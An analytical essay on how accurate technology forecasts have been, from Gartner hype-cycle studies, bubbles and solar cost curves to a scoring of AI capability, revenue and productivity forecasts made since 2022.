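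Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on Gartner's hype cycle charts since 2000. Only a handful appeared early and then moved through the phases in roughly the right order, and more than 50 appeared in a single edition and never again. Most of the important technologies adopted in those years were missing from the charts while they were new. Icon Ventures wrote that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". In a passage that David Gerard quotes, Mullany writes that the median technology doesn't follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because they remember past predictions as better than they were and forget the technologies that failed.

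*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) extends Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and the magazine's own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again.

If a fifth of all technologies complete the cycle, and four in ten of those that enter the trough recover, then about half of all technologies enter the trough (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). Roughly three in ten enter it and stay there. The other half have no recorded slump, either because people adopt them smoothly or because they fade without one. The calculation assumes that both estimates use the same list of technologies, and that a technology that "rises again" becomes widely used.

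On these figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. Critics of hyped technologies usually assume a much lower chance, while promoters take Gartner's curve to mean that recovery is certain.

### What the counts leave out

The two reviews disagree about individual technologies, even though both relied on Gartner's charts. Mullany put cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had followed the curve. According to The Economist, cloud computing grew in "a pretty straight line" with no euphoria and no bust, and the idea of a 3D printer in every home has not come back. Whether 3D printing recovered depends on whether one considers its use in factories or in homes. Judgements like this could easily change the estimate of a fifth to a tenth or a third.

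Gartner also chooses which technologies go on the chart. Gartner (2016) said it picked that year's emerging technologies from more than 2,000 candidates, and the chart has room for a few dozen. The Economist's figure of one fifth is therefore a share of the technologies that Gartner thought worth showing to executives. Technologies that attract no attention are less likely to be chosen, so the charts probably overstate how often technologies, including successful ones, go through a peak and a slump.

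The bigger gap comes from technologies that Gartner drops without explanation. They may have failed, merged with something else, changed their name, or become too ordinary to mention. If 100 technologies enter the trough, 40 visibly recover, 40 visibly fail and 20 vanish from the chart, the share that never recovers is 60% if the missing 20 are counted as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 40% if they all succeeded. Technologies can also enter the chart late. David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, with no earlier peak.

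The number of technologies that a study finds completing the hype cycle also depends on how long it follows them. Gartner now says that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, though some "fall off along the way". The company's 2003 guide allowed up to 20 years. A researcher who used the shorter period would count many slow technologies as failures. These would have included artificial intelligence, because research interest in it was declining as late as 2020, according to The Economist.

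Gartner's analysts believe in the hype cycle and decide where each technology sits on it, so they have a reason to move technologies along the curve in order. If most technologies don't follow the curve even on Gartner's own charts, the model is unlikely to do better on independent data.

These studies all test the shape of a curve that mixes attention with use, not whether forecasts were too early. Amara's law is about the gap between what people expected and what happened. To use the studies as evidence about forecasts made in a boom, a researcher would have to collect the forecast dates people gave at each technology's peak and calculate delay ratios.

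### Bubbles, and technologies that escaped them

To learn why some new technologies start a boom and others don't, researchers need to compare the two groups, so charts of hyped technologies alone aren't enough. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, lists 58 technologies, only some of which produced a bubble in share prices. The list includes electric lighting, vulcanised rubber, insulin, television and online commerce.

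Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland identify four features that help cause a bubble. One is uncertainty about whether and how a technology will make money, because nobody can refute a bold estimate when there are no profits to check it against. Another is "pure plays", firms whose success depends almost entirely on the new technology. The university's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* gives the example of electric cars. Tesla and General Motors both make them, but investors who want to bet on electric cars find Tesla more exciting.

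The third feature is a story that aligns investors' beliefs, often after a well-publicised event. The fourth is a supply of novice investors, whom the first three features help to attract. All four can be present before prices fall, so an observer could look for them during a boom.

This makes their model more useful than a rule based on crashes, but their definition of a bubble still depends on how the episode ended. They told Maryland Today that bubbles are episodes in which "investors drive up prices and get fooled". A steep rise that later profits justified therefore doesn't count as a bubble, so their list can't show how often steep rises end badly. Greenwood, Shleifer and You could measure this because their rule uses only past prices, and they found that crashes followed about half of the rises.

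The share of new technologies found to produce bubbles also depends on which technologies a study includes. Alina Sorescu and three co-authors studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found share-price bubbles for about 73% of them. But researchers recognise major innovations in hindsight, and a list that included the failures of those years might give a quite different share.

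Radio illustrates the difference between forecasting a technology and betting on a company. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, a share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929, and $15 in 1932. Adjusted for dividends, the price didn't return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company earned most of its money from television. But the proportion of American homes with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Someone who forecast in 1929 that radio would soon be in most homes would have been right, and could still have lost almost everything on the shares.

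Claims made during the 1990s bubble were easier to check at the time. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the much larger chain Toys "R" Us. Goldfarb and Kirsch recount that eToys's chief executive claimed revenue was growing by 40% a month. At that rate, sales would grow 57-fold in a year, which no toy shop could keep up for long. eToys filed for bankruptcy in March 2001.

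### Forecasts scored in bulk

Fye and colleagues scored a large number of forecasts and found that success rates dropped sharply for those that looked more than ten years ahead. The forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This is the most direct evidence against a general tendency to predict dates that are too early.

Fye and colleagues left out events that had not yet happened. This removes some of the forecasts that were too early by the widest margin, so the errors look more evenly balanced than they are. The study also didn't separate forecasts made during booms from the rest.

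The second limit matters more, because a balanced total can hide a strong bias in one group of forecasts. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts were made during booms and 16 of these were too early, while 34 of the 80 made in calm periods were too early. The total would be 50 early and 50 late, even though 80% of the boom forecasts were too early, compared with 42.5% of the others.

They also found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. This seems to fit the internet boom, when BCG correctly predicted that electronic trade between businesses would grow enormously but expected this too early.

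Fye and colleagues allowed a margin of 30%, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years either way and a twenty-year forecast by six. The longer forecasts still did much worse, so their lower accuracy isn't just due to missing by more years.

In Kott and Perconti's set of 81 military forecasts from the 1990s, those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. Albright had found the same advantage for computing in the 1967 list, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots. Kott and Perconti didn't separate forecasts made during booms from the rest either. Most of their sources were about the future of war and were written after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Western defence budgets were shrinking but computing was booming.

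Governments have run larger exercises with the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a questionnaire, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and then answers again. The Japanese government ran the first of a series of these surveys in 1971, asking about more than 600 possible developments over the next 30 years. Japanese researchers later judged that about two-thirds of these developments had happened at least in part, but only a little over a quarter had happened completely. The survey can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on which figure a forecaster quotes.

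Britain ran a similar survey in 1994. Fredrik Brandes later checked its estimates for chemicals, energy and retailing, and found that the experts had generally been too optimistic about timing. The British survey covered whole fields of technology, not just the fashionable ones, so ordinary optimism may explain much of the error.

The Japanese government has repeated its surveys about every five years, and some topics recur. A researcher could therefore compare the dates that experts gave for the same topic before, during and after a boom. The surveys use the same method each time and don't select experts for boldness. If the expected date moved closer during the boom and further away afterwards, the difference would measure the effect of the boom's mood on forecasts.

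### Solar power and mobile phones

Some well-known forecasts were too low from the beginning. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar power capacity. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016. Even Greenpeace, an environmental group that campaigned for solar power, projected only 921 gigawatts by 2030, and the world passed that in about 2022.

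In the early 1980s, the American telephone company AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey how many mobile phones there would be by 2000. As the story is usually told, McKinsey predicted about 900,000. The United States alone had more than that in 1987 and about 109 million in 2000. AT&T stayed out of the business for years, then paid more than $11 billion for a mobile phone company in 1994.

| Forecast | Level forecast | Date given | Year reached | Delay ratio |
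|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, 2009 | 244 GW of solar power | 2030 | 2016 | 0.3 |
| Greenpeace, 2009 | 921 GW of solar power | 2030 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| McKinsey, between 1980 and 1983 | 900,000 mobile phones | 2000 | 1987 | 0.2 to 0.35 |

These cases fit the second half of Amara's law but not the first. The agency's projection implied growth of about 12% a year. At a steady rate, that would have meant about 32 gigawatts in 2012, when the world had about 100. The forecast was already far too low after three years, so it did not overestimate growth in the short run.

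The agency has a partial excuse, because its main projection was a scenario rather than a best guess, and assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and add no new ones. But it also expected the amount of solar power installed each year to level off, and repeated this in later editions while installations kept rising.

Shares in solar companies collapsed after 2008, and the American manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. An investor who judged solar power by its shares would have placed it in the trough of the hype cycle, even though installations were growing by about 40% a year.

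Survivorship bias affects these examples as well. People retell the story of the 900,000 phones because mobile phones succeeded. Iridium, in the same industry, forecast too much demand. It launched a satellite phone service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later with a small fraction of the customers it had planned for.

Expert forecasts of energy costs have been too optimistic about nuclear power and too pessimistic about solar. Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

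### Forecasting from cost records

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond wanted a method that didn't depend on expert opinion, which they thought useful but open to herding and vested interests. Their method uses only the past cost of a technology, so excitement about its future has no direct way into the forecast. They assume that costs follow a generalised version of Moore's law, falling by a roughly constant percentage each year, with random shocks. In symbols,

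y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is that year's shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher level.

To forecast, they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from today's cost. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. Shocks will accumulate between now and the forecast date, and the average from the past may differ from the true average. Combining the two gives the expected squared error for a forecast τ years ahead:

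K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the usual size of the yearly shocks. The τ term inside the last bracket comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average, which has a larger effect on forecasts further ahead and a smaller effect when there are more years of data. The fraction in the middle corrects for having to estimate K from the same short record.

A hypothetical technology's logarithmic cost has fallen by 0.1 a year, or about 10%, over 20 recorded changes, with yearly shocks also of 0.1. The table shows the forecast, the range within a typical error on either side, and how many years of progress that error equals.

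| Years ahead | Forecast cost (today = 100) | Range for a typical error | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 47 to 79 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 37 | 24 to 55 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 to 26 | 6.7 |

For a ten-year forecast, a typical error is therefore about four years either way, or a delay ratio of roughly 0.6 to 1.4. The error in years grows with the horizon, but it shrinks as a share of the horizon, from about half at five years to a third at twenty. The forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored became less accurate at long range even as a share of the horizon. If the two sets are comparable, accumulated bad luck doesn't explain why people's long-range forecasts fail so often, but the comparison is loose because a gradual fall in cost is easier to forecast than a single event.

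Farmer and Lafond tested the method by choosing past dates, forecasting from the data available at each, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Basing each forecast on only five past changes let them make 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies, 6,391 of them no more than 20 years ahead. They report that the errors agreed well with the theory once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next.

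Farmer and Lafond's main example is solar panels, whose cost fell from $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013. They estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024 the price was well under half its 2013 level. In 2015, their method gave good reason to expect cheap solar power, regardless of what had happened to panel makers.

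They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, roughly in proportion. By their fitted line, a cost that falls by 0.1 a year has shocks of about 0.096, and one that falls by 0.5 a year has shocks of about 0.4. The two are about equally hard to forecast when errors are measured in years of progress. So fast progress alone is no reason to trust forecast dates for a technology less.

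Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced so far, instead of to time as Moore's law does. *Technological Parasitism* quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicts too high or too low a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

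The method's measured accuracy depends on which technologies Farmer and Lafond tested. They started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They chose which to remove using the full cost record, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would never become cheaper. The error estimates therefore apply to technologies that will keep improving, and a forecaster also needs to know whether a technology will do so. The sample also includes only technologies that survived long enough for someone to record their costs, and 39 of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals.

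Cost is also closer to capability than to adoption or impact. Halving the cost of panels makes solar power more attractive, but how soon a country gets a tenth of its electricity from them also depends on its grid, laws and existing power stations. Even a forecaster unaffected by media hype would need to estimate the effects of these factors separately.

### The two halves of the law

The large samples give only limited support to the first half of Amara's law as a general claim about technologies. Forecasts in the British survey tended to give dates that were too early, but those that Fye and colleagues collected showed no bias in either direction, and the solar and mobile phone forecasts were too late from the start. Even among technologies that Gartner had picked out as exciting, about half never had a recorded slump, according to figures from The Economist.

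Forecasts may still run early for a narrower group, the technologies that have attracted a crowd. An observer could use the features that Goldfarb and Kirsch list to judge where to expect such a crowd. But none of the samples separates forecasts made in booms from the rest, so they cannot be used to confirm this narrower claim or measure the error. The online shopping forecasts, which ran early at the peak and about on time afterwards, remain a more direct comparison.

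The second half of Amara's law has less support. It requires a technology's eventual effect to exceed what people expected, but most technologies that enter the trough never come back, and those that do may not exceed expectations. Nanotechnology spread widely and still ended up slightly below the growth path forecast in 2001. The Economist's figure of one-fifth is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of Gartner's technologies that follow both halves of the law than to an estimate of that share. Solar power, which The Economist counts among the technologies that avoided the cycle, supports only the second half.

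Doubling the time a boom forecast allows, as the online shopping figures suggest, helps only if the predicted event eventually happens. If about three in ten technologies fall into the trough and stay there, a corrected forecast also has to include some probability that the event never happens.

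## AI forecasts made since 2022 that have come due

None of the large studies separates forecasts made during booms from other forecasts, so those from the current AI boom have to be scored one by one. The boom began after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the forecasts that have come due looked only one to three years ahead. The delay ratios below therefore use months where possible. Over such short periods, the direction of an error usually matters more than its size.

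### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. If enthusiasm makes people expect too much, these respondents should have overestimated progress.

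Five questions asked for the best score any AI system would have on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, at the end of 2025:

- RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's result.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub.
- Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions.
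- OSWorld contains simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench (1.1, against an actual 1.13) and FrontierMath (40%, against 40.7%). It was too low on OSWorld and Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure of, and these contained the true answer 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks. By comparison, Kahn and Wiener called a hundred innovations very likely and were right about 45 of them.

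One result quickly changed forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final score before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Stock analysts overreacted to fast-growing companies in a similar way, though they overshot by much more. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did not forecast benchmark scores worse than the others by any statistically significant margin.

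Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its own models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Answering 50% each time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error. The respondents' largest error was doubting that models would give meaningful help to people with only basic training in biology.

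### The pace of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then improve very quickly. It included numerical predictions for dates along the way. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded the 2025 predictions early in 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

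"Pace" is how far a measure moved divided by how far the scenario expected it to move in the same time. At a pace of 65%, everything takes 1/0.65 = 1.5 times as long as the scenario expected, so pace is the inverse of a delay ratio. An event that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of progress.

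The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%, a rise of less than a fifth of what it expected. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called this prediction remarkably close because a model released in late September scored 82%. But a delay of even one month is large for a forecast that covered about five months. The survey's outcome for the end of the year, 80.9%, was still below 85%.

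A second measure was the 80% time horizon used by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph that accompanied the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Against a corrected version, which showed the forecast its makers intended, it grew at 104% of the forecast pace.

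In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario at 70% to 90% of its pace, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%, a delay ratio of 1.3. Some of the improvement over the first grading may come from a change of method, because the second dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. The group also conceded that it had wrongly expected China to combine its AI projects by mid-2026.

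In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030, so he more or less expected the scenario to run late.

### Time horizons at the end of 2026

The time-horizon forecasts for 2026 should be the easiest to score, since the year is nearly over, but the test has become unreliable. In January Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The leading model's was then about five hours. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Steady exponential growth from five hours to 24 over the year would not have reached 12 until late July.

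The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model solved most of them. The problem has persisted. The title of METR's 20 November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and that they are getting harder to measure.

Figures from inside companies are lower. A central version of the *AI 2027* forecast had AI succeeding 80% of the time, by the end of 2026, on tasks that take a person about three working weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both October rates are well below 80%.

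In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so his criticism is fair for anyone who treats a METR horizon as a measure of ordinary work. But OpenAI's tasks are from AI research and METR's are mostly from software, so OpenAI's figures can't show that the forecasts were wrong about METR's test. Success on the longer OpenAI tasks also nearly tripled in seven months.

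### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. In its 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT appeared, the median specialist expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. None of them solved the hardest problem that year, but several got a perfect score in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

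Later panels have made the same kind of error. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #196* that about a year later Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

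The experts did think such a result more likely than not, but they were wrong about the timing. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years gives only a 4% chance in the first year. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies.

The panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming-contest problems. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 Hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that experts expected a score of 33% in 2030 and that an OpenAI model reached that score in late 2025. AIGazine is a minor news site, so this is weak evidence, but the direction fits the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports that earlier specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.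 The panel's forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### Dates from company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October, seven months after the forecast, he said that the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which gives a delay ratio of 1.2 against the six-month limit.

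Anthropic's own figures are inconsistent. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming product, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of its code. In June the company said that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. If the share was below 90%, the forecast had still not come true at Anthropic after 14 months.

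Nobody counts the code written in the whole industry, but most firms use AI less than Anthropic does. If Amodei meant all code, his forecast had probably not come true by December 2026, which gives a ratio of at least 3.5. The share of lines written by AI is also a poor measure of its share of the work, since engineers still decide what to build and check the result.

Amodei made a stronger claim at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry was six to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. The six-month date passed in July 2026, and the 12-month date is January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a model's training, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

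Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. Whether the original forecast has now come true depends on what "smarter" means, since a system that helps to prove the Riemann Hypothesis can still be poor at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none did the work to the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

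The table shows how accurate these capability forecasts were. For the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the dates when AI reached the forecast score are estimates that assume steady progress through 2025.

| Who | When made | Forecast | Date given | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | AI wins maths olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 | 0.4 |
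| Superforecasters, same tournament | 2022 | AI wins maths olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 | 0.2 |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | 2025 | Not on a strict reading | at least 1.5 |
| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | 62% on Cybench | End of 2025 | 82% | 0.6 |
| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | 60% on OSWorld | End of 2025 | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | 1.1 on RE-Bench | End of 2025 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
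| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 80.9% | more than 1 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | October 2025 at Anthropic, by his account; probably not yet in the industry | 1.2, or at least 3.5 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | at least 1.8 |
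| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | All graded measures for 2025 | 2025 | 65% of the pace | 1.5 |
| Expert panel | 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem | 2040 | November 2026 | about 0.1 |
| Expert panel | Published 2026 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2030 | Late 2025 | close to 0 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | 12 hours by March, no firm later figure | probably below 1 |
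| Amodei | January 2026 | AI does most software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet | at least 1.8 for the earlier date |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Open | none yet |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of the last forecast coming true at around 6%. Most longer-range forecasts are also still open. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away.

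### Revenue, users and firms

People who follow AI closely underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

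From a starting point of $6.4 billion, revenue would have reached the forecast $16 billion in about seven months, a delay ratio of 0.6. Respondents were most overconfident on this question, with only 58% of their 80% ranges containing the answer.

*AI 2027* came closer. It forecast that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. It also forecast that the company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October.

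Anthropic underestimated its own growth. In October 2025, according to press reports, it was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. In April 2026 it announced annualised revenue of more than $30 billion. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, so Anthropic's target implied a sharp slowdown. The AI Futures Project also expects growth to slow, to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

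Financial analysts also underestimated suppliers' revenue. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts in 2023 kept raising their estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2024 and 2025, because the large cloud companies bought more of its chips than expected. Forrester also kept raising its forecasts of online sales during the internet boom, but those forecasts were too high.

The use of AI by people and firms grew somewhat more slowly than forecast. In late 2024 OpenAI aimed for a billion ChatGPT users within about a year, but it had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The Census Bureau asks American firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. In early 2024, 5.4% used it, and firms' expectations implied a rate of about 6.6% by early autumn. The actual rate passed that level around the start of 2025, a few months late, and reached almost 10% that August.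 The Bureau later widened the question to cover more kinds of use, which raised the reported rate, so newer figures aren't directly comparable.

| Who | When made | Forecast | Date given | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firms, Census Bureau survey | Early 2024 | 6.6% use AI | Early autumn 2024 | About the start of 2025 | about 1.5 |
| OpenAI | Late 2024 | 1 billion ChatGPT users | End of 2025 | 900 million in February 2026 | at least 1.2 |
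| AI Digest survey | End of 2024 | $16bn revenue at three companies | End of 2025 | $30.4bn | 0.6 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $18bn revenue at the leading company | End of 2025 | About $20bn | just under 1 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading company is worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 | about 2.5 |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Up to $26bn revenue | End of 2026 | Over $30bn in April 2026 | 0.4 |

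Revenue can grow faster than the number of users if existing customers spend more. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top 10% used at least $23,000 each. A forecaster who knew how many people would use AI could still have greatly underestimated revenue.

### Work, profits and research

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that tested forecasts of how much time AI would save programmers. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

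The result applied to people using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well. A later METR study, cited by the AI Futures Project, put programmers' speed with AI at 1.04 to 1.2 times their speed without it. METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects studies of several kinds of work, in which marketing output rose by 50% and productivity rose by 26% in software development and about 15% in customer support. AI helped less with tasks that needed deeper reasoning.

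Benefits on single tasks may not show up in a company's accounts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. When the consultancy McKinsey surveyed about 2,000 managers in mid-2025, 88% said their organisations used AI regularly in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. A material change in output should have affected profit at more companies, though profit is not the same as output and Altman said only that the change "may" happen. The gap between use and profit could also be the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend on reorganising before they gain from it.

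Many early impact forecasts can't be scored. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise American productivity growth by almost 1.5 percentage points a year over a decade, but that decade starts only when adoption is widespread. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That did not happen in the first year, but the forecast runs to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the largest technology companies to keep hiring few entry-level workers in 2026, and full-year figures are not yet available.

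The largest measured effect so far is on AI research itself, and forecasters underestimated it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI.

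*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses METR's findings to estimate how much AI alone has sped up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* placed that speed-up five months later, in about April 2027, so the delay ratio is 0.8. In the group's most aggressive model three months before the update, this outcome had a less than 4% chance.

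According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24 times, which is within the range Greenblatt predicted.

Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The 80% is a guess. Staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than the measured acceleration, but the 2025 trial shows how unreliable such reports can be. The speed-up of AI research was one of *AI 2027*'s worst predictions when the scenario was graded for 2025, largely because its authors had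 lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. Repeated revisions to the present value make the speed-up hard to forecast.

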